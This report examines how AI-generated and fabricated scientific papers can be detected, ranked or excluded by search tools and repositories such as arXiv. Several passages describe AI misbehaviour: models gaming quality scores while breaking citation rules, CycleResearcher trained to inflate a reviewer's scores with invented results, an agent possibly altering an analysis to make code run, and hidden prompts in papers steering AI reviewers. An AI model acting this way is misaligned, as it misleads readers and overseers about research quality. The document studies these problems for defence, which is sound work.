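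Image checks can find pictures that appear twice, possibly rotated, cropped or under a different label. In a 2016 study, the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues checked 20,621 biomedical papers by eye and found inappropriately duplicated images in about 4% of them. Software now compares a paper's images with each other and with those in published papers. Some matches are innocent, for example when two experiments share a control. Matching can't detect a newly generated image, because there is no original, and it is rarely useful for papers based on survey data, which usually have no photographs.

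References are the easiest part of a paper to check automatically. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) describes RefChecker, which looks up each reference in several databases and then searches the web for those it can't find. It ignores small errors such as a wrong year. About one in 20 of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had at least two references that were probably fabricated. The share was similar at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference. One large scan cost about $0.04 a paper. At that price, arXiv could check its 40,363 submissions from September 2026 for about $1,600.

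References often fail database checks for innocent reasons. *Testing Our Foundations*, by Denny and colleagues, examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases the reference was correct in the PDF and the publisher's database had garbled it, and another 188 were acceptable variants. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), a model with web search rechecked 75 references that three databases had failed to confirm and found eight. An early version of the manuscript checker in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) raised 1,334 alarms about missing references in 27 real papers, mostly because it searched by title when a reference had no DOI. The same checker found 67 of 68 planted errors, such as a citation with no matching entry in the reference list, with no false alarms.

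Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference. Given one fabricated and one real reference from a model whose output it hadn't been trained on, it rated the fabricated one as more suspicious about 83% of the time. That might help people decide which references to look up first, but it is far too inaccurate to justify accusing anyone.

Reference checks miss papers that cite real works for claims those works don't support. They and all the other screeners also miss invented data in papers with clean reference lists, unless the data leave a trace such as a copied image.

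### Measuring how a paper fits together

In *Science or Slop?* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tried to measure weak reasoning. They noticed that each part of a generated paper can look plausible even though the parts don't connect, and called this "scientific slop". Their benchmark, SciSlopBench, pairs each of 390 generated papers with a human-written paper accepted by a leading venue. The automated system FARS wrote 143 of the generated papers, and the other 247 are all the submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written mainly by AI. The two papers in most pairs address the same research problem and make the same kind of contribution, such as a new method, but some of the Agents4Science pairs are less closely matched.

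Each of the six measures is a rate between 0 and 1, and higher means worse. The *cross-section reference* measure is the share of a paper's sections, figures, tables and similar items that no other section mentions. A paper with five sections and five tables scores 0.6 if other sections mention only four of these ten items. In a well-connected paper, the discussion might refer back to the table that supports its main claim.

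*Citation isolation* is the share of sentences citing earlier work, in the introduction and literature review, that cite only one work. "Lee studied fasting in mice" counts as isolated, while "Lee found a smaller effect than Park" doesn't. The score is only a rough sign of understanding, because a sentence that cites two works isn't counted as isolated even if it doesn't explain how they are related.

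The other four measures cover text that repeats earlier sections, claims that come before their support, method diagrams cluttered with experimental details or results, and results without a concrete example. The combined score is calculated by averaging the measures within each of three groups and then averaging the three group scores.

Pairwise accuracy is how often a method rated the generated paper in a pair as more suspicious. The last column is the share of generated papers the method caught at the threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones.

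| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | 90.5% | 64.8% |
| Combined score | 85.9% | 27.2% |
| Citation isolation | 79.3% | 44.4% |
| Repeated text | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Binoculars | 68.7% | 23.8% |
| CycleReviewer (AI reviewer) | 68.5% | 5.4% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 61.5% | 14.6% |

A search engine can't use pairwise accuracy, because it has no matched human paper to compare with each new one. At a fixed threshold, the combined score caught only slightly more generated papers than Binoculars and far fewer than its best component. Averaging may have diluted the strong measures with weak ones. The measure for concrete examples, for instance, is always 0 or 1, and at any threshold it either caught no generated papers or flagged more than 5% of human ones.

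Counting cross-references worked best and needs no language model. But if 60% of the papers in a collection were weak, a filter with the same error rates would still leave more than a third of the remaining papers weak. The method might also do worse outside the benchmark. The team worked from source files for the human papers but had to reconstruct 229 of the generated ones from PDFs, and any cross-references lost in the process would make the generated papers look worse. Papers from FARS and the Agents4Science entrants may also have traits that papers from newer systems lack.

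The two AI reviewers were small models by current standards, so their poor results don't apply to the best systems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested newer models on papers without planted errors. GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to 15 machine-learning papers, and a panel judged 12 of the objections clearly false. That is only 9%, but almost one per paper, so an engine that demoted every paper with an objection would demote nearly everything.

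SciSlopBench compares generated papers with accepted human ones, so a high score could reflect machine authorship, poor quality or both. To separate the two, Oh and colleagues applied the combined score to ICLR submissions and compared it with the reviewers' ratings. As ratings rose from 2 to 9, the estimated probability that a paper was generated fell from 26% to 12%. The score also separated rejected from accepted papers better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025. Most of those years predate ChatGPT, so the score must partly measure something that reviewers dislike in human work. The text detectors did worse than chance in most of these comparisons, scoring accepted papers as slightly more machine-like than rejected ones.

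This makes the score a better candidate for ranking than a text detector's, though its link to reviewers' ratings is modest. Papers with lower ratings had higher scores on average, but there were many exceptions. Reviewers' ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality.

### When authors revise for the score

Once a score affects ranking, authors have a reason to improve the score whether or not the paper gets better. Oh and colleagues tested this by telling a language model how their six measures were defined and where each problem occurred, then asking it to revise the generated papers. On several measures, the revised papers soon scored better than the human-written ones.

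The revisions often did not improve the reasoning. In one paper, the model improved the score by cutting a repeated sentence along with four citations that readers needed. In another, it did so by filling the conclusion with cross-references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which supported no particular claim.

The team then added a second model that checked every change against the original manuscript, the experiment's output and its code, and reversed any change that these didn't support. In the second paper, this version added only one reference, which was to a table, and stated that the table showed the method worked at many settings. Across all six measures, the remaining gap to human papers was 63% smaller than after the best general-purpose revision.

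Papers scored better, however, when the team removed the checking step. Their average distance from human levels fell from 0.17 to 0.11, but in 23% of rounds the model broke a rule meant to protect things like citations and reported numbers. A ranking based on these measures would therefore favour papers revised without the check. A search engine usually couldn't identify those papers, because it doesn't have the experiment's records.

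Text detectors are even easier to pass without improving a paper, because only the wording has to change. Karr and colleagues ran generated abstracts through commercial software that disguises generated text, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4% of them. The detectors were far more likely to flag an honest author who used a model to polish an abstract than someone who generated one and disguised it.

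Reference checks are more useful because an author has to cite works that exist to pass one, which at least keeps false records out of the index. The cited works may still be irrelevant and the study may still be invented, but passing the check removes a real defect. Any proposed ranking signal can be judged partly by how the easiest way to satisfy it would change the paper.

### Removing, demoting or labelling a flagged paper

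Wrongly removing a paper is the hardest mistake to correct, because readers can't find the missing paper and may not know that it exists. It also harms systematic reviews, which need every relevant study. If arXiv's September submissions included 32,000 acceptable papers, a filter with a 5% false-positive rate would remove 1,600 of them. Removals on that scale are hard to justify unless a person checks each case. A retraction or confirmed fabrication is a stronger reason to remove a paper, but even then an engine can serve readers better by keeping the record with a clear notice, so that anyone who finds the paper elsewhere can learn what happened.

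Some conferences already reject papers based on the results of a text detector. Nakajima and Mizuno report that the 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, rejected 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) without review after screening them with Pangram. A conference can set rules about how authors write and ask them to explain themselves. Karr and colleagues suggest that anyone judging a flagged text should look at drafts, revision histories and the author's account of the work. A search engine with millions of papers has none of this evidence and no practical way to request it.

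People who search thoroughly can still find a demoted paper, but a nurse who reads one page of results won't see a paper that has fallen from third place to 40th. Its author probably won't notice the demotion and so can't object. The penalty should therefore depend on how strong the evidence against the paper is. A score that is only somewhat more accurate than chance might reasonably break a tie between two papers that match a query equally well, but it shouldn't outweigh a much better match.

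A label leaves the decision to the reader, so it has to include a reason that the reader can check. A reader can verify "Three of 42 references could not be found" in a few minutes, and the author can correct the list or point out that the works exist. Neither of them can settle whether a paper was "Probably written by AI", and that label would describe a large share of new papers, good and bad. Labels also have a limited effect, since some systematic reviewers used paper-mill articles as evidence even after journals had retracted them. Nor do labels change the order of results, which matters because *Nature* found that suspected paper-mill articles on cancer attract more citations than genuine ones, according to Lacsina.

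A false flag harms the author, and text detectors are more likely to wrongly flag someone who needed help with English. Biomedical papers from countries where most people don't speak English natively show signs of AI assistance about twice as often as others. Flag rates also vary by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts in Karr and colleagues' sample and 26.6% of the theology abstracts, though some of the flagged authors had probably used AI.

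Generated papers that a detector misses harm readers. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram missed 45.2% of rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. A search engine that relied on Pangram to rank papers would protect readers least in the health sciences, where a fabricated study can do the most damage.

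## Search assistants that read papers and judge them

AI research assistants run a search, read the results, and return either a shortlist with explanations or a finished answer with citations. Tay, in *Scholar Labs Early Review*, calls tools that return a shortlist "deep search" and tools that write a report "deep research". With a shortlist, the user still chooses which papers to believe. A written report merges retrieval, selection, ranking and synthesis into one response, as *Eliot* (2026) points out, so the user may never see which papers the assistant rejected.

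### From a question to a cited answer

OpenScholar, a free system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is unusually well documented. The paper *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes each step the system takes to answer a question. Suppose a nurse asks OpenScholar whether fasting lowers blood pressure.

1. A language model turns the question into search keywords. A sound paper that uses different terms may drop out here, while a formulaic paper with all the usual terms stays in.
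2. The system collects candidates from three places. Its own store holds 45 million open-access papers, cut into 250-word passages, and it takes the 100 passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. It adds the ten most cited papers for each keyword from Semantic Scholar and the top ten results of a web search limited to academic sites. Sorting by citations excludes most new papers, good or bad. The other two routes have no such barrier.
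3. A reranker scores each passage against the question. It learned from a language model's ratings of relevance, so it removes passages that are off topic, but not invented ones. The system then adds a bonus for citations and keeps at most three passages per paper. Six papers that repeat one finding could still supply 18 passages.
4. The language model drafts an answer, writes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if a comment identifies a gap, and revises. It could leave out a study with poor methods, but the passages it has may not describe the methods.
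5. The model checks that the retrieved passages support the answer's claims, and adds citations where they are missing. An invented trial passes, because its text fully supports the claim.

Academic search assistants rarely cite papers that don't exist. Tay explains one way to prevent such citations. Each stored passage has an identifier, and the language model cites a passage by writing only its identifier. Ordinary software then checks that the identifier belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the stored reference. This guarantees that the cited paper is in the index, but the model can still misreport its findings, and the paper can still be worthless.

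In tests by Asai and colleagues, GPT-4o without search fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Sixteen scientists also compared OpenScholar's answers with answers written by experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it used a small model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. In these tests, a citation was accurate if the cited passage supported the claim, so the results don't measure how often OpenScholar relied on unsound papers. *Nature* published the work in February 2026, and OpenScholar's developers stress that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to Nature Asia (2026).

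### What the tools disclose about quality

Google introduced Scholar Labs in November 2025. According to Google Scholar's blog, the tool breaks a question into topics and relationships, searches Google Scholar for all of them, and explains how each paper it picks might help. A spokesperson told infoDOCKET (2025) that the explanation draws on the paper's full text where Google has it. When Tay tried the tool on its first day, it ran 11 searches for one question. It judged papers one at a time and stopped after finding 50 relevant ones or examining 300. Tay saw no citation-only entries in the results, perhaps because they contain too little text to assess.

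In its announcements, Google describes the selection as a search for papers that best answer the question, and doesn't mention a filter for low-quality or retracted papers. A later feature, Quick Read, generates a summary of a paper that includes a section on caveats. This could alert a nurse to a small sample, but only after the paper has appeared in the search results.

Consensus discloses more about how it ranks papers. It takes the top 1,500 results of a combined keyword and vector search and reorders them by relevance, citations, recency and the journal's reputation, according to Singapore Management University Libraries. Finally, it reorders the top 20. Consensus also shows how much the papers it finds agree, which can mislead users if several papers repeat the same weak analysis.

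Elicit's *Filter by journal quality* describes a slider that filters papers by SCImago Journal Rank, which measures a journal's prestige by the citations it receives. Users can limit results to the top quarter of journals or to any ranked journal, but the default setting includes unranked journals. They can also filter by type of study, such as randomised trials, though a paper reporting an invented randomised trial would pass that filter.

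### Tests with retracted papers

Retracted papers make a convenient test because a public record shows that the journal has withdrawn them. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) tested four research tools in June with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. None of the tools mentioned a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and the number of retracted papers it cited fell from 18 to five in a repeat test in August.

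In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they requested an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. They asked every question twice.

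| Tool | Retracted papers cited, of 21 (MIT Technology Review) | Retracted papers in topic overviews without a warning, of 15 (Labenbacher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 18, later 5 | 6 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | not tested |
| Perplexity | 11 | 6 |
| Elicit | 5 | not tested |
| SciSpace | not tested | 8 |
| ScienceOS | not tested | 6 |
| Claude | not tested | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5 | not tested | 3 |
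| Gemini | not tested | 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | not tested | 2 |

The last column covers the overview and the list of relevant articles, which are most like an ordinary search. A tool did well there if it warned about the paper or left it out, so a tool that lists few papers has an advantage.

ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers, the best result. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, the three tools built for research, did so for none. That comparison is a little unfair to them, since a search tool may be unable to explain why a journal retracted a paper. But their topic overviews were no better than those of the general chatbots. When the team repeated the questions, Consensus also changed its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 19 of 75.

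*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* (Tay) reports a smaller test, with a question taken from the title of a widely publicised retracted study of mentorship. Elicit and Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction, while scite, SciSpace and Undermind summarised the study without a warning. ScholarQA had missed every retraction among the papers it cited in the MIT Technology Review test, so it may do better when a retraction has attracted wide attention.

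All these tests are from 2025, and the Consensus result shows how quickly a rate can change once a company fixes its data. The researchers also asked about topics where they already knew of a retracted paper, so the rates for ordinary questions should be much lower.

Language models that answer from memory do worse. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, collected 217 widely discussed articles, most of them retracted and the rest under some kind of doubt. They gave ChatGPT 4o-mini each title and abstract 30 times and asked for a report on the article's quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the articles received fairly high scores. They also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true, and it answered positively two-thirds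 of the time.

The model might have been able to identify the retractions if asked directly. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this ability in three downloadable models without web access. They correctly identified only 12% to 18% of 161 retracted articles, even though all the retractions were well known and at least nine months older than the models' training data. When they did report a retraction, the reasons they gave were usually wrong. They also wrongly reported retractions for about 0.1% of other articles.

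Looking up the paper in a database is much more reliable and needs no judgement from the language model. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), OpenAlex had marked 392 of 397 retracted papers as retracted. These were ordinary papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, so the lookup was easier than it would be for recent retractions.

### Where retraction notices get lost

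A retraction warning can be lost at any step between the journal and the search tool. The journal acts first, and may put a banner on the article, change its title, publish a separate notice, or do all three. Retraction Watch collects these decisions by hand, and Crossref distributes the list. Indexes such as OpenAlex can then mark their records, and search tools can remove or label the papers in their own copies.

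Publishers use different labels for papers with problems. MIT Technology Review lists "correction", "expression of concern", "erratum" and "retracted" among the terms they use, for reasons that range from bad data to conflicts of interest. A separate notice has its own DOI, so software has to connect it to the original paper. When Thelwall and colleagues combined two lists of retractions, some papers appeared twice because the databases had handled characters such as Greek letters and hyphens in the titles differently. Retraction Watch's co-founder, Ivan Oransky, doesn't call its database comprehensive, because nobody has the resources to build a complete one by hand.

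Search tools also have to use the retraction data. In 2025 Elicit said it removed papers that OpenAlex had marked as retracted and was still adding other sources. Ai2 said its tool didn't automatically detect or remove retracted papers. According to Tay, most academic search engines don't check for retractions during a search, so their results depend on how recently they updated their copy of the data.

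OpenScholar's text collection, peS2o, contains many retracted papers without their retraction notices. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* searched it for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 and found about 12,200, including nearly half of the retracted papers in health and biology. For 79% of the papers in a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model that reads only these passages can't detect these retractions, even with a stricter prompt.

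Even a tool that handles the publisher's version of a retracted paper correctly can return an old preprint or a copy on an author's website. Retracted papers also continue to gain citations, and a tool that ranks by citations counts all of these citations in their favour. In the same study, 53% of a sample of retracted papers had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Most had very few, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations.

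*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI research systems based on how they treat retracted work:

score = 1 − (retracted papers used as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim).

An answer with 20 supporting citations scores 0.95 if one of them is to a retracted paper and carries no warning. Because retractions are rare, a system that ignores them might still average about 0.998 across ordinary questions. The score is therefore informative only for subjects where retractions are common, such as some areas of cancer research.

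Journals haven't retracted most suspected paper-mill articles, so an assistant can't exclude them by checking for retraction notices.

Limiting an Elicit search to ranked journals will probably exclude most predatory journals, which charge authors but do little or no real peer review. It will probably also exclude preprints and sound work in small journals. Filtering by prestige works less well against paper mills, because suspected paper-mill articles also appear in highly cited journals.

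### Asking a model which papers are good

If no list identifies the bad papers, an assistant could use a language model to judge each one. Thelwall tried a simple version of this on articles from eight journals published by MDPI, prompting three models to check whether each article's methods contained any "clear errors". Gemma 3 flagged 97% to 100% of the articles, depending on the journal, and GPT OSS flagged 58% to 95%. In a manual check of 30 articles, some of the supposed errors were false, some were slips such as a missing decimal point, and only two might have been serious. A model that flags nearly every paper can't be used to rank them. Newer models should be more accurate, and prompting for a score instead of a yes or no would at least make ranking possible.

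Some automated reviewers agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford compared GPT-4's comments on papers with those of human reviewers. For papers from *Nature* journals, about 31% of GPT-4's comments matched a given reviewer's, while about 29% of one reviewer's comments matched another's. But human agreement is a low standard, since two committees that judged the same submissions to the NeurIPS conference in 2021 disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them.

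Agreement with human reviewers is also easy to overstate. *Prompt-to-Paper* (Kamran, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) reports that CycleReviewer, an automated reviewer, predicted papers' average scores with 27% less error than individual human reviewers. Suppose papers' average scores typically differ from the overall mean by 1 point, and each reviewer's score typically differs from the paper's average by 1.4. A program that gave every paper the overall mean would then have about 29% less error than the reviewers, even though it doesn't distinguish between papers. CycleReviewer may well distinguish between them, but its error rate alone doesn't show that.

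CycleReviewer also gave good scores to papers with invented results. CycleResearcher, the system that wrote them, makes up its numbers instead of running experiments. Its papers averaged 5.36 out of 10, against 5.24 for human preprints. Since the developers had trained CycleResearcher to raise CycleReviewer's scores, this is mainly evidence that a system can be trained to write papers that score well with a particular reviewer.

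It is less clear whether automated reviewers prefer generated text in general. In Druck and Smith's experiment with web pages, models favoured their own articles but not other AI-generated ones. In *LLM-REVal*, a 2025 simulation of peer review, model reviewers scored model-written papers markedly higher than human-written ones. If newer models do the same, a ranking based on their scores would favour generated papers for reasons unrelated to the evidence in them.

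Authors can also manipulate an automated reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* found 17 arXiv papers with instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, hidden from human readers in white text or tiny type. Software can catch this by comparing the text in the file with what appears on the page. It is much harder to detect an author who has revised a paper until the reviewer's score went up.

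Prompt-to-Paper automatically writes bioinformatics papers for about $0.31 each, a fiftieth of the price that Sakana AI quoted for its first system. It then revises each paper for up to 60 rounds against a quality score, keeping a new version only if it scores at least as well as the last. A language model's rating makes up 55% of the score, and another 20% comes from surface features such as the number of words and tables. Revision raised the scores of five papers by an average of 18 points out of 100.

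Some of that gain may be real, because the system also runs new analyses every ten rounds and copies the results into the text. One human reviewer gave the five finished papers an average of 7 out of 10, but that rating doesn't show how much the revisions improved the research. If a search engine used a similar score, papers would rank higher for both extra analyses and extra tables, and the score wouldn't easily distinguish the two.

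### Checking whether a paper is new

Novelty is a narrower question than quality, and a model can support its answer with evidence that a reader can check. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a paper with earlier work. A language model first extracts the paper's main task and up to three claimed contributions, then writes six to 12 search queries. For one paper on training AI agents, the searches returned 2,328 records. The system kept only the records that the search engine had rated a perfect match, removed duplicates, and took the top 50 for the main task and the top ten for each of three contributions. Removing duplicates again left 73 papers.

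The model then sorts the papers on the main task into a tree of topics and compares the full text of the others with each contribution. It has to quote passages as evidence, and separate software checks that they occur in the papers. It also looks for passages of at least 30 words that the new paper has copied or reworded. Zhang and colleagues ran the system on more than 500 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference and published the reports. Their preliminary analysis suggests it can find closely related work the authors missed.

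A check like this suits formulaic papers. For the six papers on one lifestyle score and kidney disease, for example, it should show that the later ones added little. It might also catch reworded copies that a plagiarism checker misses, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The filter doesn't use citations or journal prestige, which helps obscure authors but also lets worthless papers count as prior work. A sound study could then seem less original because someone had already generated a paper claiming the same result. An invented trial of a new drug would look highly original, while a careful replication would do badly even though readers need it. The stricter analysis of vitamin D and depression, for example, addressed the same question as three weaker papers and was valuable because its answer was different.

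### Testing the result itself

An automated reviewer gives an opinion about a text. Verification repeats part of the work to check whether the result is the same. The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Cost per paper | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating reported statistics | The numbers in the paper are consistent with each other | Under a cent once software has extracted the numbers | Papers without suitable statistics |
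| Re-running the code | The code and data produce the reported numbers | Cents to a few dollars for a small analysis, up to millions for training a large model | Papers without shared code, most laboratory work, interviews |
| Reanalysing deposited data | The result holds up under another analyst's choices | Hours or days of an expert's time, less with a capable model | Confidential patient records, company data |
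| Checking a formal proof | The theorem follows from its formal statement and the accepted axioms | Seconds to hours of computing, once someone has written the formal proof | Anything that depends on observation |

Recalculating a paper's statistics requires only the paper itself. Suppose 20 patients rate their pain in whole numbers and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The ratings would have to add up to 69.4, which is impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers published this test in 2016. A program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics reported with them. When Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran it on psychology papers from 1985 to 2013, half of the papers it could test had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an error that might have changed the conclusion. Most such errors are probably honest mistakes, and these checks won't catch a forger who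 invents a whole spreadsheet and calculates the statistics from it.

Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen (2024) tried to re-run the Python notebooks (files that combine code with its output) behind thousands of biomedical papers. Of 10,388 notebooks whose required software they could install, 1,203 ran without errors and 879 gave the original results. Missing data files and outdated software explain many such failures, so a failure is weak evidence that the paper is wrong. Coding agents can now repair many of these problems cheaply, but an agent told to make the code work may do so by changing the analysis, so someone has to check its edits.

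Reproducing a paper's numbers by running its code doesn't show that the paper is worth reading. Prompt-to-Paper inserts the output of its own code into each manuscript, so the numbers should match when someone else runs the code. A formulaic paper on a public health survey should pass this check for the same reason.

Reanalysis goes further, because an analyst can test whether the result depends on a questionable choice. For an NHANES paper, that could mean adding omitted survey years or adjusting for diet. Because the data are public, a model could do much of this work for many papers at once.

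Deposited data can also reveal fabrication that isn't apparent from a paper's text. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. Carlisle judged that 67 of the 153 trials with a spreadsheet of individual patient data (44%) contained false data, compared with 6 of the 373 trials without one (2%). Part of the gap arose because the editors had requested some spreadsheets for trials they already suspected. But many of the signs, such as blocks of identical values for different patients, were visible only in the spreadsheets. Reanalysis won't expose invented data that are internally consistent and free of such patterns.

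Formal proofs are the easiest case for a search engine because the author, or the author's model, does the hard work of writing the proof, and anyone else can check it for very little money. A search engine could therefore cheaply sort large numbers of generated proofs into valid and invalid ones, though not into important and trivial ones.

None of these checks can show that a laboratory experiment works. Someone has to repeat it, which is slow and expensive. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and, after eight years, had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Repeating a hospital trial wouldn't even prove that the original patients existed. Someone would have to inspect the hospital's records, and a search assistant has no authority to request an inspection.

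## Limits on what enters repositories and indexes

A search engine ranks papers anew for every query, but a repository decides only once whether to post a paper. If arXiv declines a worthless survey, no search engine has to rank the arXiv copy. Mistakes last just as long, and although an author whose paper is wrongly declined finds out and can appeal, readers can't tell that the paper is missing. Posting a paper that should have been declined is also hard to undo, because arXiv treats every announced paper as part of the permanent record. It can mark a paper as withdrawn, but it considers a request for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to post the paper.

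### How arXiv moderates submissions

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subjects they cover. They look at each submission before it goes online, move it to another category if necessary, and can decline it if it lacks originality or misrepresents its data. They don't send authors comments. Software also picks out suspicious submissions, which staff and moderators hold back for a closer look. Rejections have increased and holds have increased even faster, according to CERN Courier (2026).

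Even a small shortage of moderators' time can cause long delays. Suppose moderators can handle 38,000 submissions a month and receive 40,000. The backlog grows by 2,000 a month, and after a year a new paper waits about 19 days. Dietterich told Gault that good papers can already wait days or weeks.

### arXiv's rules since October 2025

In October 2025 arXiv stopped considering computer-science surveys and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. 404 Media reports that arXiv was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule, since moderators had previously accepted such papers only as exceptions, usually from known researchers. Authors now have to send proof of acceptance with the paper, according to The Decoder. Outside reviewers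 now judge the quality of these papers, but a sound survey may reach arXiv months later than before.

Since 21 January 2026, people submitting to arXiv for the first time have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Until then, an email address at a university or research institute was enough. The astronomer Ralph Wijers told Jones (2026) that arXiv wanted to curb the growing number of fraudulent submissions. An endorser confirms that the author belongs to the research community, but doesn't have to check the paper's results.

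On 14 May, Dietterich announced one-year bans for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. The penalty applies to all listed authors, according to Economist Writing Every Day. arXiv requires "incontrovertible" evidence, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper or a leftover note to fill in the real numbers. A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal, The Next Web reports. After the year, arXiv may accept only peer-reviewed work from the author, typically until three such papers have gone through. If the paper lists a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the collaboration to find and discipline the person who posted it.

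These bans are penalties for carelessness, whether a person or a language model wrote the text. arXiv still lets authors use language models if they disclose significant use and take responsibility for the result.

On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. The limit of three active submissions at a time dates from 2024, according to 闻乐 (2026), and remains in force. A rejected paper counts towards the monthly limit because moderators have spent time on it. Revised versions of existing papers have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

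Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains the cap on arXiv's behalf. Writing a paper used to take so long that moderators only had to restrain a few people who submitted far more than everyone else. Language models have removed that natural limit, and September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

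The cap didn't stop the growth in its first month. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, compared with a rise of about 18% between the same months in 2024. The cap may therefore have slowed growth a little, but one earlier year is a weak basis for comparison.

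A cap like this can't reduce the total much unless a large share of papers comes from prolific submitters. Suppose 95 out of every 100 submitters send one paper a month and the other five send five each. The cap cuts their total from 120 papers to 105, or by 12.5%. If submissions keep growing by 40% a year, the total will return to its old level within five months. But arXiv mainly wants to free its moderators' time, so the number of papers on hold and the average wait would be better measures of success than the total.

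### Objections to arXiv's rules

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the bans. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that thousands of arXiv manuscripts a year probably contain fabricated references, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv pursued only a few cases, an offender's chance of being banned would be small.

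Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin replies that research has many rules but few ways to enforce them, and expects the ban to affect mainly paper mills. A year without arXiv is a serious loss in physics or computer science, so even a small risk of a ban might persuade an honest but hurried author to check the references. A mill has less reason to worry if it can replace a banned customer with another. The immediate problem is catching fabricated references, since most of those in Zhao and colleagues' data passed arXiv's moderation. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that detection tools exist but take a lot of work to test and install, and soon go out of date as models and authors adapt.

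The endorsement rule is hardest on newcomers without contacts. A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor, but someone working alone may have to write to strangers, and some established authors refuse all requests because they have no time to assess them. A refused author can still submit to a journal or post the paper on a personal website. The best defence of the rule is that an institutional email address is easy to get and reveals little about the person. But a well-connected author of bad papers can get an endorsement as easily as a good researcher can, and nothing obvious stops a paper mill from paying for one.

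Avasthi (2026) argues against the cap in a post organised with Claude's help. A laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years of work, and a researcher who uses AI well may legitimately produce more than two a month. The cap makes them wait, although arXiv attributes much of the strain to a small group. Authors may also hold back unusual papers, because a rejected paper still counts towards their limit of two.

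The cap applies only to the person who submits, so anyone with willing co-authors can avoid it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting, and arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate. Coordination solves the problem for most honest groups but does little for someone who publishes alone. A paper mill can also rotate submitters, though each one now needs an endorsement. The two rules therefore work better together, because a mill needs another endorsed account for every two additional papers a month.

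Moderators could already limit individual authors before October, which weakens Avasthi's argument that arXiv should target the worst offenders instead of imposing a uniform cap. Targeting individuals required moderators to judge each person. A uniform cap takes less work and treats everyone alike, but it delays some people who have done nothing wrong.

### Other repositories and indexes

Smaller repositories have the same problem and fewer people to handle it. The engineering repository engrXiv (2025) declined roughly half of its submissions in 2025 after receiving many that were coherent enough to pass a casual glance. SocArXiv now accepts only social science and has suspended submissions of technical papers about AI. Its moderators also check new versions of papers, so an author can't get a harmless draft accepted and then replace it with something else.

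bioRxiv posts research papers and not reviews. Its screeners look for plagiarism, unscientific content and possible dangers to public health. SSRN also relies on basic checks by its staff. In August 2025 its estimated rate of fabricated references was about five times arXiv's, but the two repositories cover different subjects, so the difference may have little to do with screening.

Scopus and Web of Science can stop listing a journal, which affects far more papers at once. In March 2023, Web of Science dropped more than 50 journals, including 19 from the publisher Hindawi and one from MDPI that had published about 17,000 papers the year before. Wiley, which owns Hindawi, retracted more than 8,000 Hindawi articles that year, many of them linked to paper mills. Delisting keeps out a journal's later papers, good and bad, but those already in the database normally stay.

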